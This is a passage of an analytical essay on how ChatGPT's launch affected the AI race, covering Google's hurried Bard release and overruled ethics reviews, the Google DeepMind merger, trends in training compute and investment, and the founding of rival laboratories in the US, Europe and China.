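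At a staff meeting on 2 March, one employee described the demonstration as "demoralizing", and another said that launching AI looked like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Mollman (2023) reports in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* that Pichai rejected the criticism on the grounds that Google had been working on AI for a long time. The second employee and Pichai were both partly right, since the model was old but the decision to launch it was sudden.

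### What happened to Google's safety reviews

In January 2023 The New York Times reported that Google planned to fast-track fairness and ethics reviews and "recalibrate" the amount of risk it accepted. Google could instead have assigned more reviewers, which would have let it launch Bard sooner and check it just as thoroughly.

The fullest account came in April. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprinted a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. It said that Google had told staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products not to get in the way of its generative AI tools. It also described three events in particular:

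- In December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group that upholds Google's AI principles that compromises might be necessary. Google scores products on several measures before launch. Child safety would still need 100 percent, but for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent" might be enough instead of 99.
- In February, an employee wrote in an internal message group that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people saw the message. Other testers said that Bard's advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash and that its advice on scuba diving could kill someone.
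- In March, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards and called it an "experiment".

If the fairness score is the share of tests a product passes, lowering the standard from 99 percent to between 80 and 85 percent allows 15 to 20 times as many failures. This is only a rough estimate, because Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the score and Gennai was suggesting a range in a meeting.

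Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to her reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. A Google spokesperson said responsible AI remained a top priority and the company was still investing in the teams working on it. The responsible AI team had lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs, when Google laid off about 12,000 employees in January.

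Several of the people Bloomberg quoted had left Google unhappily, and others at the company thought its checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than its competitors. But Gennai's own statement confirms Bloomberg's main point, that reviewers raised concerns and more senior people decided to launch anyway. That does not prove the launch was a mistake. The reviewers warned of false, biased or harmful answers, and nobody seems to have shown that Bard caused serious harm.

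Google's reviews were also weak before ChatGPT. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in some sensitive areas and in Google's cloud business. Google had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in December 2020 and February 2021 after a dispute over research. Bureaucracy was also partly why Google had kept its chatbots in the laboratory. One former employee said engineers had so much trouble getting access to Google's best models that they often experimented with other companies' models first.

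Google's attitude to risk had still clearly changed. The Mainstream attributes the delay in releasing a chatbot to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements that sound confident. In April 2023, a month after Google opened Bard to the public, Pichai told CBS that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem". *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) reports that he also saw a mismatch between how fast the technology was changing and how fast society could adapt. Google had decided to release a chatbot without solving the problem that kept it off the market in November 2022.

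In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis, who then led Google's AI work, acknowledged that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. He was competing in that race himself, but he was speaking generally, not about Bard.

### The merger that formed Google DeepMind

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the California research group where much of the work on the transformer was done. Hassabis was chief executive of the new organisation, Google DeepMind, until August 2026. He had once hoped for years of slow scientific work, but he responded to ChatGPT's launch by saying "This is war", according to Fortune (2026). Huxiu reports that he welcomed the merger and told people that building products would not distract him from AGI.

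In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects, so it had to merge the efforts and put its best researchers and its chips into one. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean had urged the company to pool its computing, but its leaders had not acted. The rising cost of training would probably have eventually forced a merger, or at least a joint project, but ChatGPT led to the merger that spring.

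The merger complicates the idea that ChatGPT simply added competitors, because it replaced two Google teams that could build frontier models with one that was stronger than either. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested merging rival projects to make a race safer. Google instead merged two groups it already owned, to beat an outside competitor. Hassabis says he is proud of "getting the shipping culture going", meaning releasing products quickly and taking calculated risks.

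Google DeepMind released its first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger, and announced an upgrade, Gemini 1.5 Pro, two months later. OODA Loop described this as "a dramatic shift in pace of research and releases". The upgrade could take in about a million tokens of text at once, but OpenAI announced its video generator, Sora, on the same day, and Sora got most of the attention.

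It is harder to say whether ChatGPT made Google's models themselves arrive sooner. Google already had LaMDA and PaLM and had been designing its own AI chips for about a decade, so it would almost certainly have trained a successor to PaLM in 2023 anyway. Pooling its researchers and chips may have improved that model or brought it forward by some months, but nobody has published an estimate.

GPT-3 may have affected Google's models more than ChatGPT did. According to Huxiu, DeepMind planned a language model with 64 billion parameters in 2020, then raised the figure to 280 billion after OpenAI published GPT-3. If that is right, OpenAI was already influencing Google's model development two years before ChatGPT changed what Google was willing to release.

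### How much sooner Google released a chatbot

Pichai guesses that Google would have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway, which would have been roughly February to May 2023. Google opened Bard to the public in March, so if he is right, ChatGPT hardly changed the date.

That is hard to reconcile with what Google's leaders said and did at the time. Ghahramani had ruled out a wide release "at this stage" four weeks before ChatGPT launched. Dean was still defending a conservative approach two weeks after the launch, and in March Google's own reviewers thought Bard was not ready. In December, after ChatGPT had become a sensation, Pichai told staff that 2023 would be a "point of inflection" for AI in conversation and search, and that Google could "ship new stuff", according to Slashdot. Because of their timing, his remarks are weak evidence of an earlier plan.

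The answer also depends on which alternative history Bard is compared with:

| What happens instead | When Google opens its chatbot to the public | How much sooner it really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google follows the schedule that Pichai described | February to May 2023 | Up to two months |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Google takes as long to respond as it did in reality | Early July 2023 | Three and a half months |
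| No rival's chatbot becomes popular, and Google waits until its reviewers are satisfied | 2024 or later, as a rough guess | Nine months or more |

The July date is the best guide to the effect of OpenAI launching ChatGPT early. It is the date of GPT-4's release plus the 111 days between ChatGPT's launch and Bard's public release. A world without OpenAI is closer to the last case, though another company might still have forced Google to act. Character.AI, founded by former Google researchers, was already attracting users, and Microsoft wanted a way to compete in search. But Meta's failures with BlenderBot and Galactica would have given Google's cautious executives more arguments for holding back.

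Economic theory gives a reason to doubt that Google had to hurry. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two companies, each deciding when to release an AI system. The system improves with time, but more and more slowly. Later profits are worth less, and the company that releases first gets a larger share of the market.

Suppose that a system's quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), and that companies discount future profits by 10 percent a year. A company without a rival releases its system after ln(11), or about 2.4, years, at 91 percent of the best possible quality. If the first company to release gets 60 percent of the market, fear of coming second makes a company willing to release after only about 0.7 years, at 51 percent of the best possible quality.

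Qi's model fits OpenAI's behaviour in November 2022, when OpenAI heard that Anthropic had a chatbot, but it doesn't fit Google's. In the model, a company that can no longer be first gains nothing by rushing, so it does best by waiting the full 2.4 years. Google acted as though it would lose more users with every extra month, an effect the model leaves out. Google may have been right, since people form habits and Microsoft was going after its main business. But Google later caught up by putting Gemini into products that billions of people already used, which suggests that it could safely have waited longer than its leaders thought in December 2022.

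The date of Bard's release, the lower standards for launching it and the timing of the merger all look like effects of ChatGPT, but most of the technology does not. OpenAI's defenders therefore have good grounds for saying that Google already had the models, but that argument does not apply to how Google released them.

### OpenAI's own "code red"

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3. After spending two hours with it, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, announced that he was giving up ChatGPT, which he had used every day for three years (Smith, 2025, *‘I’m not going back’*). The next month Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI. According to Qi, he did so because Gemini had surpassed ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and he moved resources away from planned products to speed up the company's response.

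OpenAI says it declares code reds all the time, so the phrase may mean less there than it did at Google in 2022. OpenAI's code red also involved a change in priorities, and there is no comparable reporting that OpenAI overruled its safety staff. But OpenAI did face pressure from Google. Gemini had 900 million regular users by May 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

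Altman has said that Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper*, 2025). Google did respond urgently, with a code red, a 100-day deadline and the return of its founders, but Hassabis says it took a year to 18 months to rebuild its systems so that new models could reach its products quickly. Google released a weak chatbot quickly but took much longer to become a strong competitor. ChatGPT gave it the reason to do both, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Google.

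## Investment and computing power before and after ChatGPT

The main drivers of the AI race are training compute, the abilities of the best models, and the money that companies and investors put into AI. If ChatGPT changed the race, at least some of these should have jumped or sped up in 2023. If the race was coming anyway, they should have kept growing at about the same pace as before.

### Growth in training compute

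Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the training compute of notable AI models, such as widely cited ones and those that set records on well-known tests. In its data, training compute grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024, and by about 4.4 a year from February 2022. The 90 percent interval for the later period runs from 1.5 to 11.8, which is too wide to show whether growth slowed sharply, sped up sharply or barely changed.

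Comparing three of the largest models of their time is simpler. The growth rates here follow from Epoch AI's compute estimates and the release dates:

| Model | Released | Calculations in training | Growth per year since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 times |

xAI's Grok 4 is the largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known. OpenAI was already preparing GPT-4 in 2022, so the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 owes little or nothing to ChatGPT's success. The growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 came afterwards, and it was slightly slower. Two growth rates are a tiny sample, and a laboratory may have trained something larger without saying so. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, also gives a single rate for frontier language models, about five times a year since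 2020.

Epoch AI checked its data up to May 2024 for changes in growth by fitting curves with a break at a variable date. For language models, the best date for a sudden break was November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The match is probably a coincidence. A steady-growth curve scored better after a penalty for complexity, and the curve with a break won in only 35 percent of random resamples of the data. The interval for the break date ran from January 2018 to November 2023. The estimated growth rate after the supposed break was 71 times a year, with an interval from about 4 to nearly 10,000.

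Epoch AI did find two changes in the growth rate of training compute, but both were slowdowns that came before ChatGPT. Among the ten largest AI models of any kind, growth slowed after 2018 to about 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that researchers could draw on cheaply until training runs grew so large that they needed dedicated clusters of chips. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about five times a year around the middle of 2020, close to the publication of GPT-3. Language models had started small and grown much faster until they caught up with the largest systems of other kinds.

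Even without OpenAI, somebody would probably have trained AI systems with ever more compute, since the general trend was already steep. It is less clear that they would have used it for language models so soon. OpenAI did much to bring about that choice with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### How large a jump the trend could hide

A smooth trend is weak evidence that ChatGPT had no effect, because the effect critics have in mind is small compared with the growth. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and ChatGPT brought every later training run forward by four months. The largest run on any given date would then be about 1.6 times (4^(4/12)) as large as it would have been without ChatGPT.

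Individual models deviate from the trend by more than that. Epoch AI extended a trend of fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 to March 2023 and got 1 × 10²⁵ calculations, half of its estimate for GPT-4. At that rate, a factor of two is six months of growth. A forecast made in June 2020 would have been less precise, because the earlier data supported growth rates anywhere from three to seven times a year. Over the 2.8 years to GPT-4's release, those rates give totals from about 6 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵, so a model trained with three times as much computation as GPT-4, or a third as much, would also have looked normal.

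Averaging over many models reduces the scatter, but there are too few models to detect a 1.6-fold shift. If models typically fall a factor of three above or below the trend line, a test would need about 45 on each side of ChatGPT's launch to distinguish such a shift from chance, even if the growth rate were known exactly.

Gemini Ultra shows how hard it is to detect an effect of Google's "code red". Google announced the model, its largest that year, in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ on the trend of fourfold annual growth and 8 × 10²⁵ on a fivefold one. That puts it about two months ahead of the first trend or three and a half months behind the second. Epoch AI checked whether Google had sped up and found no decisive evidence.

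The test can rule out a very large effect. Bringing compute forward by two years would have made the largest training runs 16 times as large, and there was no jump close to that size in 2023.

The more serious weakness is that there is no comparison case without OpenAI. Its models are part of the trend, and the extrapolation starts from GPT-3. The growth in compute also depended on spending. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023. If spending on the largest training runs had stayed flat, their compute would have grown by about half each year instead of fivefold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending.

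That spending was rising long before ChatGPT. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, so growth at that rate would put a comparable run at about $140 million by GPT-4's release. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost "more than $100 million". The two figures count costs somewhat differently, but GPT-4 was roughly as expensive as the trend implied.

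If the cost of a frontier training run kept growing 2.4 times a year, it would reach about $2.5 billion by November 2026. Google's reluctance to pool its chips before ChatGPT suggests that companies might not have paid that much for a technology without a popular product. If costs would have flattened without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT kept them on trend, but a test for a change in the trend would not detect that effect.

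### When models began to improve faster

More compute matters mainly because it makes models more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many standard tests into one number. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 6 points a year on this index from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until early 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained about 14 points a year since the first one came out in September 2024.

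Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures of ability to test whether progress had sped up. Three showed acceleration, and a split between reasoning models and earlier ones best explained it. Those three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and laboratories can train models intensively. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

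These data can't show whether ChatGPT changed the pace, because they include almost nothing from before its release. Epoch AI extended one earlier version of the index back to December 2021 but warned that its figures from before 2023 were very uncertain. The clear change in the trend came almost two years after ChatGPT's release.

But OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so critics could fairly count the 2024 bend as a better example of acceleration than the launch of ChatGPT. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released a reasoning model in January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's first. It scored 140 on the index, against 143 for OpenAI's best at the time. DeepSeek may have been close already, or it may have moved quickly because OpenAI had shown that the method worked. The effect of GPT-3 is ambiguous in the same way.

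Progress may have sped up again in late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. Extending the trend for reasoning models gives about 168, which puts the model roughly five months ahead, though they cautioned that it was only one data point. According to Globaia's summary, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If METR is right, the pace now depends partly on AI help with research, which any laboratory with strong enough models can use, whoever started the race.

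### Microsoft's fear of Google in 2019

Fear of Google had already led to large investments in AI more than three years before ChatGPT. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent Satya Nadella and Bill Gates an email with the subject line "Thoughts on OpenAI". A heavily redacted version became public in 2024 through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google.

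Scott wrote that he had at first been "highly dismissive" but "got very, very worried" when he looked into the gaps between Google and Microsoft in training models, Quartz reported. Gmail's sentence completion was "getting scarily good", and Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning, according to Business Insider (2024). Thurrott's *Fear of Google Pushed Microsoft to OpenAI Partnership* quotes Scott as saying that Microsoft had very smart people working on search, vision and speech, but that the core deep learning teams within those groups were very small and their ambitions constrained.

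Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, according to Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*. That summer Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Confino (2024) traces the start of Microsoft's AI investment to this exchange. That may be somewhat overstated, because the subject line suggests that the executives were already considering a deal, and the email may have justified the investment more than it caused it. But Scott was writing privately to his bosses, so there is little reason to doubt that Google worried him.

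The email helps OpenAI's defenders, since it shows that before OpenAI had a product worth copying, Microsoft had already decided it had to catch up with Google. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would still have worried about falling behind and had the money to respond. But it would have had to build up its own small teams, which would probably have taken longer. The largest language model it had announced by early 2020 was about a tenth of the size of GPT-3.

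Microsoft announced another investment in OpenAI in January 2023, three and a half years after investing $1 billion. Hypebeast's *Microsoft CTO Was “Very Worried” About Google’s AI Progress* (2024) puts the partnership at $10 billion. Microsoft would probably have invested again without ChatGPT, because OpenAI had launched it less than eight weeks before the announcement and companies usually take longer than that to negotiate such a deal. ChatGPT may have helped OpenAI get better terms or a larger sum, but the tenfold increase was modest by the standards of the field. Over the same period, the cost of training frontier models rose about 21-fold at the growth rate estimated by Cottier and colleagues.

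### The jump in investment

Other investors changed course more abruptly. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 put private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024, 19 percent more than in 2023 and over 8.5 times as much as in 2022. Those ratios imply that investment rose about sevenfold in the first full year after ChatGPT, from about $4 billion in 2022 to $28.5 billion in 2023. Training costs, at the rate they were growing, would have taken more than two years to rise that much.

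Some of that money would have come without ChatGPT. Image generators had already excited investors in 2022. Microsoft's $10 billion could account for about a third of the 2023 total, depending on how much of it the index counted. Without Microsoft's share, investment would still have more than quadrupled in a year.

Competitive fear now drove investment by companies that had not been in the race. In autumn 2023 Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic, with an option to raise this to $4 billion. *Amazon's big bet on Anthropic looks even more important* (Colvin and Robison, 2023) collects press accounts that described Amazon's cloud business as scrambling to keep up after ChatGPT. Adam Selipsky, who ran that business, did not explicitly deny that it was catching up, but said the industry was only "about three steps into a 10K race". Amazon also wanted Anthropic to use its chips, a commercial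 reason to invest that did not depend on fear of falling behind.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. It links the 2023 growth to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Nvidia's new H100 chip. Nvidia designed the H100 before ChatGPT existed, and a much faster chip raises the total computing power sold even if customers spend the same amount. ChatGPT therefore accounts for only part of the sixfold growth, though nobody seems to have worked out how much.

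The largest sums are big technology companies' capital spending on data centres, chips and other long-lasting assets. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84 percent more than a year earlier and 84 percent of their total for 2024, which was therefore about $250 billion. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, which means their spending has grown about 70 percent a year since 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts 2026 spending by five companies at up to $828 billion, which has alarmed investors.

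Capital spending was already growing quickly before the boom. An index of five cloud companies' spending rose from 100 at the end of 2011 to almost 6,800 by June 2026, an average of about 34 percent a year, according to EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms’ Capital-Spending Index Nears 6,800 From Its 2011 Base* (2026). Since that average includes the boom, earlier growth must have been slower, and recent growth is at least twice as fast as it was then. Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The fastest growth in these figures came two to four years after ChatGPT, when companies could point to paying customers and reasoning models as well as one popular chatbot.

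### Where the extra money went

Chip sales grew sixfold in 2023, while the compute used in the largest training runs kept to its old trend, partly because most of the new chips did not go into those runs. Epoch AI notes that the top frontier laboratories leave a lot of AI compute to others. Companies also need chips to answer users' questions, and many more companies began training their own models.

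Epoch AI's capabilities index includes 50 model versions from 2023, made by at least 16 developers, although many of the models were small. The index leaves out earlier models, so it can't show how sharp the increase was. Data on research papers go back further. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) covers 16,979 papers on large language models posted between January 2018 and September 2023. By mid-2023, such papers made up 12 percent of all computer science and statistics papers in the study's source. The share of these papers whose first author had never published on language processing was flat or falling for four years after 2018, but rose from 41 percent in 2022 to 50 percent in 2023.

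Many of these newcomers were applying language models to their own subjects, so not all of them sped up frontier research. Among papers about computers and society, the share about language models rose from 0.8 percent before 2023 to 16 percent that year. These included work on safety and ethics. Google's share of language-model papers fell from 6.7 to 3.8 percent. Movva and colleagues suggested that competition might be leading large companies to do less basic research or keep more of it secret.

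ChatGPT explains why so many investors and researchers entered the field in 2023 more easily than the transformer or better chips do. Those advances would eventually have made language models useful to many of these people, but the transformer had been available, and chips had been improving steadily, for years before then. Rising budgets, the scaling laws and competition with Google, which all came before ChatGPT, together are a better explanation for the steady growth of the largest training runs.

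Musk's remark that all roads lead to acceleration is most convincing about the largest training runs, which would probably have reached a similar size within months of when they did, as long as somebody kept funding them. It is much less convincing about investment and the number of companies building language models. Both rose sharply in 2023, and without ChatGPT they would probably have risen later and perhaps more gradually.

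## The spread of rival laboratories in the United States and China

Former OpenAI leaders and staff founded several of the companies that joined the race. Dario Amodei and his colleagues left in late 2020 and started Anthropic. Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, launched xAI in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese laboratories did not originate at OpenAI, but OpenAI's models may have changed what they built and when.

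### Why Anthropic's founders left

The usual explanation for Anthropic's founding is concern about safety at OpenAI. DT Next's *For OpenAI's Altman, Anthropic's Amodei competition getting deeply personal*, a reprinted New York Times article, says Amodei thought Altman was commercialising AI too quickly. Fortune reports that the founders left partly because they worried that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety.

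In *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, Amodei said that his disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over safety was "not sufficient to leave", and that he left because he did not think they were honest about their motives. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he led the GPT-3 project, but the people above him made the decisions on governance and safety studies.

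The fullest account of the split is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima, that draws on interviews with people at both companies. Much of it is about power and credit. In 2018 Altman promised Amodei that Greg Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Amodei then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him. Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project. Amodei was angry to be left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. By early 2020 Altman was accusing the siblings of plotting against him, and they were shouting at him in a conference room.

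Other quarrels were about how to develop AI. In 2016, before Amodei joined, Brockman argued that AI developers should tell the whole American public what was coming, while Amodei wanted to tell the government first. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting. In his last weeks at OpenAI he wrote a memo contrasting companies that sell products with companies that work for the public good. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

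When Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Reporting to the board would have given him more influence over releases, but neither condition was a safety rule. Amodei probably wanted a different kind of laboratory because of the disagreement over safety, and he could not build it inside OpenAI because of the distrust. He has an interest in describing a rival as dishonest, but his account is fairly credible because it also plays down safety, the nobler explanation.

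Better management might have kept the group together, leaving one strong laboratory instead of two, if personal conflict was the decisive cause of the split. If the cause was concern about safety, any company that commercialised AI quickly would eventually have lost its more cautious staff.

### Anthropic's case for competing

Anthropic's founders could have started a small institute to study other companies' models. They decided to build large models themselves, and Anthropic gave its reasons in 2023:

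- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods behave as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

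The company admitted that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, and said it generally did not publish work that makes models more capable.

According to *The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's plans from inside the company, the safety work in this strategy depends largely on access to frontier technology. Anthropic could lose that access by running short of computing power, botching a major training run or missing a new kind of model, so it has to respond to every important advance by a competitor. It did so in late 2024, when Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, according to Daily Sabah.

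About a year later the pressure reversed. Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, in late 2025. OpenAI, which earned much of its money from consumers, turned towards business software and put more resources into its own programming tool, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa. By early 2026 Anthropic expected $19 billion in revenue for the year, up from $9 billion the year before. In July Musk called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026), though less than a year earlier he had said that it could never win.

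In an online discussion of Anthropic's 2023 essay *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that seemed to care most about safety, were speeding up AI by racing each other, but acknowledged that large models are expensive and that the money has to come from somewhere.

Anthropic's reasons for needing large models support staying close to the frontier, but not leading it. A company a few months behind could still study nearly all the dangers of the leader's models. In 2023 Anthropic seemed to accept this, since it waited to release Claude until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By June 2026 Anthropic was releasing models that no competitor could match.

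Two other arguments support leading. Businesses pay the most for the best models, and Anthropic needs that money to train new ones. Amodei also hopes that if most of the industry behaves responsibly, the remaining companies will have to adopt the same standards. Both arguments are reasonable, but a laboratory that didn't care about safety could also make the first.

Anthropic added few researchers to the field at first, because its founders would otherwise have kept working at OpenAI, but it did add an organisation with its own investors. Amazon, for example, was looking for a way to catch up, and investing in Anthropic in 2023 gave it one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a newcomer does as much harm by finishing just ahead of the old leader as by finishing just behind, and Anthropic has been in both positions within three years. However, the model assumes that all laboratories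 are equally concerned about disaster, whereas Anthropic defends itself by saying that it cares more than the others.

### xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Musk announced xAI less than four months after signing a public letter that called for a six-month pause on some AI development. He said its purpose was to build a good AGI that would try to understand the universe, and that it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). Kyle Kosic, who had moved to xAI from OpenAI, thought the biggest danger was a couple of organisations monopolising AI. In 2015, OpenAI's founders had given almost the same reason for competing with Google.

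Musk also had more personal reasons. Two months before xAI's launch, he called himself "a huge idiot" for leaving OpenAI before it took off (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'*). He worried that Microsoft controlled OpenAI more than its leaders realised, and he objected to companies profiting from AI. xAI did recruit Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. But Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014 and started his own AI company only after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous without him, so fear of AI explains his interest in the field better than the timing of xAI.

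Sutskever was one of the board members who voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and he said within days that he regretted it. His new company's stated plan was to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing before then, so that commercial pressure could not hurry the work. Among OpenAI's offshoots after Anthropic, it has the clearest safety motive. But Sutskever could hardly have kept working under Altman after the failed attempt to remove him, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced his decision to leave.

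A laboratory with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, does not push competitors to launch products early, which was the main harm people blamed on ChatGPT. It still competes for researchers and chips. If it succeeded, others would also have to react to a very capable system they had not seen develop in stages, a situation OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment is supposed to prevent.

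When Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, she said she wanted time and space for her own exploration. Her company, Thinking Machines, promised to make AI easier to understand and to adapt to each user's needs. It presented itself as a different kind of product company. She did not accuse OpenAI of recklessness in her farewell, and neither did the company in its founding announcement. Ordinary ambition is enough to explain the company's founding, and it was helped by investors willing to commit billions of dollars to well-known researchers with no product.

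### Meta's Llama and Mistral

Meta released the first Llama models to researchers in February 2023. Copies leaked within about a week, and anyone could then download them. Meta had trained the models between December 2022 and February 2023, during ChatGPT's first months, but a project on that scale needs planning, so Meta had probably decided on it before ChatGPT came out. GPT-3 was a more important influence than ChatGPT, since Meta had already built OPT-175B to reproduce GPT-3.

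ChatGPT's influence is clearer in Meta's business plans than in its release of Llama to researchers. Within days of that release, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and let most businesses use it for free. This reduced the advantage of companies that sold access to similar models, including OpenAI, and gave developers a strong model to build on. Meta would probably have released a research version of Llama in 2023 without ChatGPT, but it is less clear that it would have let businesses use Llama so soon.

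Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch came from DeepMind, where he had worked on the study that corrected OpenAI's scaling advice, and Lample and Lacroix had worked on Llama at Meta. None of them needed OpenAI to learn how to train a language model. But Mistral raised about €105 million when it was a few weeks old and had no product, which would have been very difficult before ChatGPT.

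### Chinese models before ChatGPT

China had large language models well before ChatGPT. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 large Chinese models, including image and video generators. One was released in 2020, 18 in 2021 and seven in 2022, the last on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT.

GPT-3 was a reference point for many of the rival laboratories. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, said in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* that people in China discussed GPT-2 less than people abroad did, and that researchers disagreed about whether it was only brute force. GPT-3 made people "sit up and take notice", he said. Older systems needed a long chain of steps to analyse a sentence, whereas GPT-3 took in the sentence and answered well. He and his colleagues concluded that it might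 be a turning point for the field.

In March 2021 the government-sponsored Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) presented a group of models called Wu Dao 1.0. Synced (2021) introduced Wu Dao by citing GPT-3's success and described it as an effort to develop China's own large models. OpenAI did not offer its paid service in China, and Ding and Xiao found that this made Chinese commentators anxious about being shut out of the technology. Companies therefore had a commercial as well as a patriotic reason to build their own models.

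Three projects show how close China came to matching GPT-3:

| Model | Developer and date | Parameters | Training compute compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, April 2021 | 207 billion | About a fifth |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, October 2021 | 245 billion | About 12 percent more |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, BAAI and Zhipu, August 2022 | 130 billion | About a seventh |

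Huawei's PanGu-α came out only 11 months after GPT-3 and had more parameters, but Huawei's team stopped training it early, after 40 billion tokens. Alibaba stopped training its model PLUG after 35 of a planned 120 days. Ding and Xiao attribute both decisions to a shortage of computing power. Parameter counts therefore made Chinese models look closer to GPT-3 than they were.

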